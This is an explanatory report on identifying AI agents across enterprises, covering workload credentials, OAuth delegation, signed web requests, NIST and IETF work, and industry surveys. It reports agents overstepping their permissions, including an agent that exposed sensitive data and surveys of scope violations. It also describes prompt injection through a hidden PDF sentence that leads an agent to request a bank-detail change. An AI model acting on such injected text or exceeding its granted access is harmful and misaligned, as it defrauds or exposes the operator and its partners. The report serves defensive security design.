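# Attestation and trust scoring for AI agents: telling an enterprise's own agents from third-party and rogue ones

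## The problem of identifying an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and takes actions, such as calling tools or sending requests to other computers, to carry out a task. Companies use agents to buy parts, answer customers and update records, and many of these agents send requests to systems owned by someone else. Security engineers call the receiving system the relying party because it relies on the evidence that comes with the request. It must accept or refuse each request, usually in a fraction of a second and without human review. To set sensible rules for these decisions, the system's owner needs to know which agent sent the request, who runs that agent, and what the agent is allowed to do.

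A manufacturer's ordering system might receive three requests in one morning. The first, from the manufacturer's own purchasing agent, is to buy 400 bearings. The second, from the bearing supplier's agent, is to move a delivery date. The third, from an agent that gives the supplier's name but that the system has no record of, is to change the bank account for payments.

The manufacturer is the operator of its purchasing agent, meaning the company or person that runs an agent and controls its keys, so its staff can inspect the program, read the logs and switch the agent off. It cannot look inside the supplier's data center, so it can judge the supplier's agent only by the message and whatever the two firms arranged beforehand. For the unknown agent, it has only the text of the request, a network address and a name that anyone could have typed. The request may be fraud, but it may also come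 from a new agent that the supplier installed last week without telling anybody, so refusing every unknown agent could block legitimate requests.

Official work has started with the easier cases. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes a project on agent identity. The project is confined to uses inside an enterprise, where a company has more control over the agents and the systems they reach, and external agents from untrusted sources are left to possible later work. This scope includes the bearing order but not the bank account, with the supplier's agent somewhere between.

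### Keys, certificates and attestation

Most proposals for identifying agents rest on public-key cryptography. A supplier's agent generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign a request to a manufacturer, the agent runs the request and the private key through a signing algorithm, which produces a short value called a digital signature. The manufacturer then runs the request, the signature and the public key through a checking algorithm. The check fails if anyone has altered the request, even by a single digit of the delivery date. An eavesdropper could still record the whole request and send it again, so signing schemes usually include a timestamp and a one-time number in the signed text, and the manufacturer rejects repeats.

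A valid signature proves that someone holding a particular private key signed a particular message, but not whose key it is. The unknown agent can quickly generate its own key pair and sign its request correctly. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, so the manufacturer has to decide which authorities to believe. It can be the authority for its own agents, and the systems whose identities come from one authority make up a trust domain. The supplier's agent is in a different trust domain, so the manufacturer must accept the supplier's authority, agree on an outside one, or obtain the agent's public key directly from the supplier through a channel it already trusts.

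Checking the signature and the certificate is authentication, which establishes who or what sent a request. Authorization then determines what an authenticated sender may do. For example, the purchasing agent may spend up to $10,000 on an order but may not access bank details, and the supplier's agent may change its own delivery dates but may not read a competitor's prices. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) was written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. It treats authorization as the central question for any service, and authentication as the source of the identity needed to answer it. South adds that when an agent acts for a person, the service must authenticate both the agent and the person, and it needs a record of what the person agreed to delegate to the agent.

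Attestation is evidence of what software or configuration is running, in a form another party can check. For example, before the manufacturer gives its purchasing agent a certificate, a separate program on the same machine can compute a hash of the agent's software (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes) and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Doing this for the supplier's agent is harder because the evidence has to come from a machine the manufacturer neither owns nor controls.

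### Four things that "agent identity" can mean

A person's identity is rarely ambiguous, because passports and employment records all attach to one body. But an operator can copy an agent's model, instructions and key onto a thousand machines, and inspecting the copies will not show which is the original. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, therefore separated four things that engineers mean by an agent's identity, and argued that confusing them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. The table lists the four, each with a change to the purchasing agent that would affect only that one.

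| Kind of identity | What it refers to | Usual record | A change that affects it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model: its weights (learned numbers) and architecture | Model card, or a hash of the weights | The AI company swaps in a new model behind the same service |
| Configured agent | Standing instructions, persona and tools | Agent card, or a hash of the instructions | An employee rewrites the instructions |
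| Workload | The particular running process | Short-lived certificate | The process restarts on another machine |
| Delegated authority | What a person or company allows the agent to do | Access token | A manager cuts the spending limit from $10,000 to $2,000 |

These distinctions matter because a credential for one kind of identity stays valid when another kind changes. Suppose the manufacturer has issued a certificate to the running process, and an employee then edits the instructions so that the agent prefers the cheapest bearing regardless of quality. The certificate remains valid because it does not cover the instructions. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". A model card does not help much either. It records training data, intended uses and test results, but it is a voluntary disclosure, and nothing in it proves that the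 model answering requests is the one it describes.

Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that delegated authority differs in kind from the other three, since it describes what an agent may do for somebody else and any of the other three can carry it. It is also the only one that leads back to a person or company with legal standing. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong part, the supplier will want to know who gave it permission, and the hash of the model's weights will not show that. According to Otsuka and colleagues, most of the security weaknesses lie in the configured agent, where an attacker can steal credentials, slip new instructions into the input or misuse tools without changing the underlying model.

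### Three kinds of rogue agent

"Rogue" is an even looser word. Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents and APIs (application programming interfaces, which let programs send each other requests), announced that 1.5 million agents at large US and UK firms were at risk of "going rogue". Its definition includes wrong decisions as well as data leaks and security breaches. The figure estimates how many agents nobody actively monitors or secures, so it gives little indication of how many have misbehaved. Gravitee also gives the share as 47%, which would be about 1.4 million of its total of 3 million agents, not 1.5 million.

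For anyone running the ordering system, it helps to separate three cases, because the defense against one does little against another.

An impostor is an agent that pretends to be a different one. The agent asking to change the bank account is an impostor if the supplier has nothing to do with it. The manufacturer can defend against impostors with authentication, by requiring a signature from a key that the supplier has registered. An impostor can't produce that signature unless it has stolen the key, and short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key stays useful.

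A hijacked agent is a genuine agent under someone else's influence. An attacker might replace part of the software in the supplier's agent, which attestation could expose because the hash would no longer match. But the attacker might instead hide a sentence in a PDF that the agent reads, telling it to request a change of bank details. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't alter the agent's software, keys or permissions, so the agent still passes every check described so far. Shadow AI Watch, a website on unsanctioned AI in companies, reports that the security organization OWASP ranks this kind of goal hijacking first among the risks of agents. According to the site, the instructions can also arrive in emails and meeting invitations, and the attack works because agents cannot reliably tell instructions from data. The useful defenses limit the damage: narrow permissions, a phone call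 to the supplier before any change of bank details, and monitoring for requests that are unusual for that agent.

A genuine agent can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. The purchasing agent might notice a low price and order ten years' supply. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* describes an agent at Meta that passed every identity check in March 2026 and still exposed sensitive data to employees who had no right to see it. Such violations seem to be common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey paid for by the security company Zenity, 53% of organizations reported agents that had gone beyond their intended permissions. Better authentication would not have stopped the Meta agent, because its identity was not in doubt. Authorization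 helps if the ordering system itself enforces it, whatever the agent's instructions. But a system that automatically refuses a $12,000 order will still accept forty orders of $9,900 unless someone has written a rule against them.

### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Many companies identify agents in ways that cannot distinguish the three requests. The most common is the API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. Suppose the manufacturer created one key for its ordering system years ago and gave it to both its purchasing agent and the supplier, and a contractor at the supplier then left a copy in a public code repository. All three requests can now arrive with the same key. The ordering system can establish only that each sender has the key, and its log shows one client. If the manufacturer cancels the key to stop the stranger, it also blocks its own purchasing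 agent and the supplier.

Giving every agent a separate key would fix the log and make it possible to cut off one agent at a time, but the keys could still be stolen. An API key is a bearer credential, which means that anyone who holds it can use it, and it travels with every request, so it can be stolen in many places. A private signing key never has to leave the machine that uses it. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that work only with a fresh signature over the details of each request, so a thief who copies the token but not the private key cannot use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since adopted, calls static API keys an "antipattern" and objects that they "do not convey identity", in a passage that appears in SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI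 Agents to Get Certificates*.

Borrowed human logins cause the same confusion. If the purchasing agent logs in as Dana, a buyer in the procurement department, the ordering system records everything the agent does under Dana's name, and the agent can do everything Dana can. The supplier's agent may be using a sales representative's login, and so may anyone who has tricked that representative into revealing the password. South observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and recommends delegation instead of impersonation. With delegation, the agent proves that it has some limited authority from Dana while remaining identifiable as separate from her. An access token can do this by naming Dana and the agent in separate fields.

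### How companies identify agents now

Otsuka and colleagues write that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having independent identities, and that the rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or human credentials. Both percentages are often cited and come from Gravitee's report *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. According to Shadow AI Watch, that report drew on a survey of 919 people in leadership and technical roles and on a separate poll of 750 senior technology executives by the research firm Opinion Matters. IT Brief UK adds that 500 of the executives were in the US and 250 in the UK, all at organizations with more than 250 employees. The two percentages describe teams, so they most likely come from the survey of 919.

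The 45.6% is the share of teams that rely on shared API keys when one agent authenticates to another, though it has taken on a broader meaning in retelling. It and the 21.9% appear to measure different things, and subtracting both from 100 does not give the share of agents on human logins.

For *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It found that 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under human identities, and 52% used workload identities, the short-lived credentials that running programs receive after checks on where and how they run. These shares total more than 100% because some organizations used more than one method. 68% could not clearly tell their agents' actions from their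 people's, and 74% said agents often got more access than they needed.

The newest and by far the largest survey is from Postman, which makes tools for building APIs. Pogorelec (2026) reported its results in November in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running in*. Of the nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives surveyed, about four in ten had not worked out at all how identity should work for agents. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about a third of companies had given every agent its own identity. Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were better organized in most respects and more likely to give each agent an identity, yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. This may be because they run more agents, though the survey shows only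 a correlation.

All of these surveys were sponsored by companies with something to sell. Aembit, which paid for the alliance's January survey and helped write its questions, sells identity management for agents. The questions also differ between surveys, so the gap between Gravitee's 21.9% in February and Postman's figure of a third in November is poor evidence of progress. Still, Gravitee and Postman both found that only a minority of companies give each agent its own identity. The alliance's 52% figure for workload identities suggests that many of the others already have systems they could use to do this.

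### Four answers

People who work on the problem disagree about what a company should ask for to identify an agent. Some regard agents as ordinary software and would issue them the workload identities that other programs already have, through standards such as SPIFFE. IETF (2026) sets out this approach in a draft that applies existing standards and defines no new protocols. Others would have each operator publish a public key and have its agents sign every request, as in the Web Bot Auth proposal, so that a company can check an agent it has never dealt with before. Supporters of remote attestation also want evidence from the agent's machine about the software and configuration running there. Some would judge agents by their conduct, using a trust score that rises or falls with an agent's record.

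## The case for treating agents as workloads

A workload is a running program that does a job for an organization, such as a web server or a payroll program. Large companies run thousands of workloads, and engineers have spent years developing standards for giving each one a name, a key and limited permissions. Kasselman and colleagues argue in their IETF draft that these standards also work for AI agents. They define an agent as "a workload that iteratively interacts with a Large Language Model" and with outside tools until the model or the program's own logic ends the task.

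Under this definition, the agent is the program, and the model is a service that the program calls. The manufacturer's purchasing agent, for example, runs on one of the company's servers. It sends the model a description of the task, and the model returns the next step, which is to look up the price of bearings. The program looks up the price and sends the result to the model. This repeats until the order is complete. Only the program contacts the ordering system, so the ordering system can check the program's certificate exactly as it checks the payroll program's, even though a model chooses the purchasing agent's requests.

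Kasselman and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that many teams designing identity systems for agents work in isolation, "unaware of applicable prior art," and risk producing systems that don't work together. If the supplier bought one of these systems and the manufacturer another, neither could check the other's agents. The older standards are widely used, and years of attacks have exposed many of their weaknesses. The draft is therefore mostly a guide to which existing standard to use for each job.

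### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue a credential

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for naming workloads and for the credentials that prove those names. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. The purchasing agent's name, or SPIFFE ID, might be:

`spiffe://manufacturer.example/procurement/purchasing-agent`

The first part after the slashes is the trust domain, and the rest is a path the manufacturer chooses. Anyone can type the name, so the agent needs a credential to go with it.

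Getting the first credential is awkward. A new program could show a password to obtain its certificate, but then someone has to store the password where the program can read it, and a thief might read it there too. SPIRE gets around this by relying on what the machine and its operating system can report about the program. It has a central server, which signs certificates for the trust domain, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent," which has nothing to do with AI.) A credential for the purchasing agent takes five steps:

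1. The helper sends the server evidence of which machine it is on. For a rented cloud machine, this can be a document that the cloud company has signed. For the manufacturer's own hardware, it can be a signature from a security chip. The server checks the evidence and gives the helper a certificate of its own.
2. An administrator registers the purchasing agent with the server. The entry contains the SPIFFE ID, the machines that may host the agent, and a list of selectors, which are properties the program must have. The selectors might require a particular system account and a particular hash of the packaged software.
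3. The purchasing agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity, over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is on the other end, looks up the properties of that process and compares them with the registered selectors, all of which have to match.
4. The helper generates a key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server signs a certificate that links this key to the SPIFFE ID, and the helper passes the certificate and the private key to the purchasing agent. By default the certificate lasts one hour. The agent can also ask for a signed token, for systems that don't accept certificates.
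5. About halfway through the certificate's life, the helper obtains a new one with a new key pair. If the administrator deletes the entry, the renewals stop and the last certificate soon expires.

A thief who copies the private key can therefore use it for an hour at most. To get a certificate in the purchasing agent's name, the stranger who wants to change the bank account would have to run a program on one of the manufacturer's machines, and that program would have to match the selectors.

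How much this protects the manufacturer depends on the selectors. If the administrator lists only the system account, any program an employee starts under that account will receive the purchasing agent's identity. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of selectors to each operator. They suggest that one check may be enough for low-risk uses, while riskier ones may need several, possibly including evidence from secure hardware. Ordinary selectors also provide little information about the model behind the agent or the instructions it is following, a gap that supporters of remote attestation want to fill.

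### Requests that pass through several services

The simplest way to use the certificate is mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the purchasing agent presents one too, so the ordering system receives the agent's SPIFFE ID as soon as the connection opens.

This stops working when requests pass through a gateway that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and opens a new connection to the destination, as they do at many companies. The ordering system then receives the gateway's certificate and can't identify which program sent the request. An IETF working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is developing standards that put the proof of identity in the request itself, so that it still reaches the ordering system when there is a gateway in between.

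Under these standards, the agent first obtains a Workload Identity Token, a signed statement that links its identifier to its public key. With each request, it sends a fresh signature made with the matching private key. The signature can be part of a proof token, a short signed message that includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a one-time identifier and a hash of the identity token. Alternatively, the agent can use HTTP Message Signatures, which cover chosen parts of the request, including a hash of its content. If someone at the gateway changed 400 bearings to 4,000, the hash would no longer match and the ordering system would reject the order.

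Replayed messages remain a risk unless the receiver checks the recipient, the expiry time and the one-time identifier. An attacker may also be able to redirect a request to another server with the same path unless the agent signs the server's name. The signature's standard field for a request's target usually covers only the path, such as "/orders."

### Recording that an agent acts for a user

A workload certificate identifies the purchasing agent but doesn't show that it is ordering bearings for Dana, the buyer. Kasselman and colleagues use OAuth to show this, the same standard apps use to request access to your calendar. Dana logs in to an authorization server run by the manufacturer, without revealing a password to the agent, and approves a limited permission, such as placing orders. The agent then authenticates to the same server with its own workload credential and receives an access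 token that lists Dana in its `sub` (subject) field and the agent in its `client_id` field.

OAuth token exchange is useful when the agent needs a further token for another system. Suppose it has to book freight for Dana's order. It sends the authorization server one token that represents Dana and another, the `actor_token`, that represents itself. The server checks both and issues a new token, which might contain these fields:

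| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Dana | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | The purchasing agent's SPIFFE ID | The program making the request |
| `aud` | The freight system | The only system that should accept the token |
| `scope` | Book shipments | What the token allows |
| `exp` | Five minutes from now | When the token expires |

The agent is the actor here, not the subject, in the terms of *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026). The freight system can apply Dana's limits and the agent's together, and its log will show both names. The exchange standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token has no `act` field, so a company that wants a useful log has to require the field. The `act` field can also list several agents acting in turn, although long chains of delegation create further problems.

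Another kind of exchange limits the damage from a stolen token. The ordering system may have separate services for prices, stock and payments. If these pass the agent's access token among themselves, a copy could end up in a log file, and a thief who finds it could place a different order. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the ordering system swap the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for this order of 400 bearings and can't be used if the amount is changed.

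The freight system may not need to know who Dana is. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning which person granted it. Flanagan worries that information exchanged to establish trust in agents could also let companies link a person's activities across many services. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens meant for one recipient. Where privacy matters most, they prefer tokens that look like random strings, so the recipient has to ask the authorization server for the details.

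### The layers of AIMS

Kasselman and colleagues call this arrangement an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. It is a model of the necessary jobs, which a company can do with one product or several. The jobs form a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below it, and the table lists them from the bottom up.

| Layer | What it does for the purchasing agent | Standards that can do it |
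|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives it a stable name | WIMSE identifiers, including SPIFFE IDs |
| Credentials | Link the name to a key | Certificates, Workload Identity Tokens |
| Provisioning | Checks the program, then issues and renews its credentials | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | Proves to other systems that it holds the key | Mutual TLS, WIMSE proof tokens, HTTP Message Signatures |
| Authorization | Obtains limited permission from Dana or in its own right | OAuth, token exchange, transaction tokens |
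| Monitoring | Records its actions and cuts its access when something goes wrong | OpenID Shared Signals Framework |

Two other parts, policy and compliance, apply to every layer. Policy is the company's own rules, and compliance means checking the logs against them.

The stack helps explain why Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern. With AIMS, the manufacturer can replace the agent's key every hour without changing its name, or cut its permissions without issuing a new key. An API key uses one string for all of this and usually lasts a long time, and replacing it means updating every program that shares it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo add that API keys give broad access to whatever the API offers, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration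 files and logs. Some older systems accept only API keys, so AIMS allows an agent to exchange its workload credential for whatever such a system requires.

AIMS also has an AI-specific rule that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials. Prompt injection works on the model, so if the model could read the private key, an injected prompt might lead to the key being revealed. If only the surrounding program can use the key, a hidden instruction in a PDF can't extract it. But the instruction can still cause the model to request a change of bank details, and the program may then sign that request correctly.

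Asking Dana to approve risky actions might stop some of these requests. Kasselman and colleagues say the approval has to go through the authorization server, which might send a notification to Dana's phone, and that a click on a pop-up in the agent's own window isn't enough. In NIST's post, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying on such approvals too heavily. People who get many notifications start to approve them without reading, and attackers already exploit this by bombarding employees with fake login prompts.

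### What the draft leaves unfinished

The draft gained support quickly. The first version, from March 2026, had authors from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity, and authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by June. Version 03 followed on July 6. The draft's status page, last updated on September 9, shows that the WIMSE working group has adopted it and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which it can still rewrite, but doesn't make it a standard. In February, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate draft from Huawei, had already proposed using the group's work to give agents independent identities.

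The claim that the standards already exist is only partly true. OAuth 2.0, token exchange and HTTP Message Signatures are finished, and SPIFFE is well established. But the WIMSE identifier, transaction tokens and the method for carrying authorization from one company's server to another's are still drafts. The specification for logging in to an OAuth server with a SPIFFE credential, which joins the two main parts of AIMS, is also a draft. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge relying on "some emergent specifications" as well as established ones.

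Yaron Sheffer, who strongly supported the project, sent the authors a long list of gaps on June 3. Bu (2026), in *Re*, a reply on the group's mailing list, quoted the list in full and backed Sheffer's request for the rule that keeps credentials away from the model. Bu wanted a separate component to hold the keys and reject any model request that broke company policy. Version 03 includes the rule but doesn't require the component.

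Sheffer's first complaint was that the draft never explains when an agent needs both a workload identity and an OAuth token. If the purchasing agent checks stock in the manufacturer's own warehouse system and isn't acting on anyone's behalf, its certificate may be all the warehouse needs. Sheffer proposed making the certificate alone the baseline and adding OAuth only when someone has delegated authority to the agent. Version 03 has no such rule, so each company still has to decide how much of the stack to install. Sheffer also thought the approach much less suited to agents rented from outside vendors, because the company using them may be unable to inspect them or install credentials in them.

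Version 03 also has no procedure for retiring an agent, though it covers how an agent gets and renews its credentials. Letting the credentials expire would stop the agent from logging in, but the draft sets no period for keeping the agent's name on file, and an investigator may need to know two years later which program placed a disputed order. According to Flanagan, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed a related problem at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November, which is that people have been vague about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If fifty copies of the purchasing agent share a SPIFFE ID, an investigator couldn't tell from the ID alone which copy went wrong.

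The largest omission concerns permissions. The payroll program needs the same access every month, so an administrator can write it down in advance. The purchasing agent might be told "make sure we don't run out of bearings this spring," and the access it needs depends on what the model decides to do. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the instruction into a list of permissions, but they treat the method as out of scope. They also leave out a common format for policies, arguing that companies differ too much. Sheffer replied that companies whose agents work together may need one. The OAuth method that AIMS suggests for requesting the user's approval doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises partway through a task.

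These omissions are serious, but they don't weaken the central argument much. A new kind of identity wouldn't help the manufacturer decide how much access to give an agent whose next step nobody can predict. The workload view helps most with identifying which program sent a request, and much less with deciding what that program should be allowed to do.

### Workload identity in use

Kasselman and colleagues describe SPIFFE as "widely deployed and operationally mature," but that track record comes from ordinary software, and they don't give an example of a company that uses it for AI agents. The best figure so far comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, in which 52% of organizations reported using workload identities for agents. That figure doesn't show how many agents had their own identity.

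Carleton, who works at Anthropic but doesn't speak for it in the draft, explains why it can be hard to give each agent its own identity. Many companies now rent agents on a hosting platform, where employees create a new one for each project or chat channel. The employee who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue credentials for the systems it will use. Rather than wait for an administrator each time, companies give all their agents on the platform one shared credential. The systems that receive their requests then can't tell the agents apart, which is the problem workload identity is supposed to solve.

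Carleton proposes that the administrator approve the platform once. The platform then signs a short-lived statement for each agent, with an identifier it will never give to another agent and properties such as the agent's team and role. The receiving company's authorization server accepts a new agent the first time it appears, and the company decides what access each role should have. This would remove most of the paperwork, but the company would have to place a lot of trust in the platform. The August version was also far from complete. A thief could use a stolen statement until it expired, and there was no way to tell other companies that an agent had permanently retired. A later version, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), lists Carleton among its authors, along with Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki, who both also co-wrote AIMS.

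### The NIST project

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 starts from much the same position as AIMS. Booth and colleagues proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) apply existing standards to agents, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. SCIM is a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, so it might help with retiring agents. The center would build working examples in its laboratories from commercial products and publish a practice guide on how to copy them. The suggested examples were agents for office work, security teams and software development. Booth and colleagues also asked the public basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to limit access when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

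Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, took a position close to the workload view. It proposed running agents in environments set up much like those of other packaged software, and attaching identity and permissions to the environment. The password-manager company 1Password was more cautious about treating agent identity as a single problem. DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026), in *NIST and AI agents*, describe it as a set of challenges that includes identification, attestation, enrollment and authentication.

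The project is still at an early stage. In November, its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the page's new term for AI), gave its status as "Soliciting Comments," with a draft project description still to come. The concept paper had listed guidelines on protecting access tokens among those the project would use, and NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on that subject in September. The blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The center has also published a summary of the comments.

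The August post by Fisher and Galluzzo, which drew on the public comments, gives the clearest sign of where NIST is heading. They want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it, and they recommend SPIFFE and OAuth as the starting point for companies. They are less confident about agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's login. Such an agent can do whatever the employee can, and the company has trouble keeping a central record of it. Consumers' agents are harder still, because a business that receives a request from one has little or no control over the agent's identity. If the customer has given the agent a password, the business may not be able to tell that an agent sent the request.

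## The case for signed requests

SPIRE can give the manufacturer's purchasing agent a credential because the manufacturer runs the machine the agent is on. The manufacturer doesn't run the machines used by agents that visit its public website. Suppose an agent from Northfield, a small bearing maker that nobody at the manufacturer has heard of, visits a page listing parts the manufacturer wants to buy. The two companies share no authority, and they won't negotiate one for a single page view.

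Supporters of signed requests would have Northfield publish a public key on its website and have its agent sign every request with the matching private key. The manufacturer's site can then check the signature on the agent's first visit, even if the two companies have had no earlier contact. The signature gives the site a name that other agents can't use, and the site can keep a record under that name from then on. It doesn't show whether Northfield makes good bearings.

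The main protocol for signed requests is Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to many websites, proposed it in May 2025. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the IETF chartered a working group that October and adopted the protocol as a working-group draft on September 1, 2026. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the adopted text. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) starts from the finished standard for signing web requests and adds rules for how a site finds the key and what it may conclude from a valid signature.

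### Why the older methods fail

Many operators identify their agents through the User-Agent string, a line in each request in which a program names itself. Anyone can copy the line, so an impostor can use Northfield's. The string also causes problems for legitimate agents, many of which drive an ordinary browser such as Chromium. Meunier and Major point out that such an agent may need to identify itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, while its operator also wants to use the same line to name the agent.

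Operators also publish lists of the network (IP) addresses their agents use. But Northfield probably rents its machines from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and publishes them in its own list. If Northfield lists them too, little ties them to Northfield rather than to another customer of the same cloud. Cloud companies also share addresses between customers and reassign them, so Rijo considers a list out of date within a week. Northfield could buy a block of addresses, but that takes money, time and specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

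A shared secret, such as an API key, can work between established partners, but an agent that visits thousands of sites would have to arrange one with each. Meunier and Major required a method that works without a prior relationship between the two sides, which rules out both shared secrets and registration at each site.

Honest operators also have reason to want a better way to identify their agents. The working group's charter, announced in IETF's *WG Action*, lists reputational damage among the harms of impersonation, and a site that blocks a badly behaved impostor may well block the real agent too.

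According to the minutes of the group's November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define its use cases before it worked on documents. Campbell also suggested mutual TLS as a method that would use fewer resources. Meunier and Major put the signature in the request itself so that it can pass through proxies and so that sites don't have to change how they set up encrypted connections. They also added a table of eight use cases, six of which need only an identifier that stays the same between visits. These six include limiting an agent's request rate and grouping its visits in a log.

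### One signed request, step by step

Northfield's agent might ask for the parts page like this (the dots replace most of two long values):

```
GET /parts-wanted HTTP/1.1
Host: manufacturer.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://northfield.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796115600;expires=1796115660;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
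Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary web request. Web Bot Auth adds the next three headers, and the label `sig1` links them.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Where Northfield publishes its keys |
| `@authority` | The signature covers the host name, so it won't work at another website |
| `@method`, `@path` | It also covers "GET" and "/parts-wanted" |
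| `signature-agent` | It covers the location of the keys, so nobody can substitute another |
| `created`, `expires` | 9:00 and 9:01 a.m. UTC on December 1, 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, which tells the site which published key to use |
| `tag` | The signature is for Web Bot Auth and no other protocol |
| `Signature` | The digital signature itself |

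An agent must sign either the host name or the page's full address, along with the location of its keys. The signature must also include its creation and expiry times, the key identifier and the tag. Northfield's agent also signs the method and the path, which are optional.

The manufacturer's web server, or a service such as Cloudflare in front of it, then checks the request:

1. It reads the three headers, confirms that the tag is right and confirms that the current time falls between the two times.
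2. It looks for a stored copy of Northfield's keys. On a first visit there isn't one, so it fetches the key directory from northfield.example over an encrypted connection. The directory is always at the same path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, and the site must not follow a redirect to another location.
3. The directory is a short file of public keys. The site picks the one whose hash matches `keyid` and stores the file for later visits.
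4. The site rebuilds the text that the agent signed. It writes one line for each covered part, using the values in the request it received, and then a line with the times, the key identifier and the tag.
5. It checks the signature against this text with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a covered part on the way.

Sometimes the site can't fetch the key it needs to check a signature, perhaps because Northfield's website is down. Meunier and Major want sites to record such a request as "unverified", separately from requests with invalid signatures. A failed fetch doesn't show that the sender is malicious or that the request is trustworthy.

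The site also has to file each key under the address it came from. If it filed keys by `keyid` alone, an attacker could publish a key at attacker.example and send one correctly signed request to get the site to store it. The attacker's next request could name northfield.example. The site would find the stored key, verify the signature and credit the request to Northfield. Northfield would have no way to notice, because the site never contacted its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require every lookup to use the address and the key together.

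Fetching an address that a stranger supplied is also risky because it might point to a machine inside the manufacturer's own network. The draft recommends refusing internal addresses and limiting the size and duration of each fetch.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message." In the example, someone with a private key matching one in the directory at northfield.example signed the host name, the method, the path, the location of the keys and the two times. The encrypted connection to the directory also shows that whoever controls northfield.example vouches for the key.

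According to the draft, a correct signature doesn't prove who runs the agent, that the agent is harmless or that the sender has permission to make the request. Somebody may have registered northfield.example yesterday to look like a bearing maker. The agent may be gathering prices for a competitor, or following instructions that an attacker hid in a document. Signing a request for the manufacturer's engineering drawings doesn't give Northfield the right to see them. Meunier and Major leave these decisions to the site.

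Even this is useful, because the manufacturer already knows some names, such as the bearing supplier's domain, which is on the supplier's invoices and emails. If the supplier's agent signs its requests, the stranger who wants to change the bank account can't produce a new signature under supplier.example without stealing a private key or taking over the supplier's website. The manufacturer gets this protection without joining the supplier's trust domain or asking an outside authority to vouch for anyone.

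With Northfield, signed requests give the manufacturer continuity. It can tell that today's visitor uses the same identifier as last week's, and it can allow, limit or block that identifier much as it now does with network addresses. Meunier and Major list continuity as the protocol's first objective and treat the link to a domain name as optional.

The identifier is the address of the directory rather than the key, so that it stays the same when keys change. To replace a key, Northfield adds the new one to the directory, waits until sites have had time to collect it, switches its agent to it and removes the old one. The manufacturer's records stay under the same name throughout.

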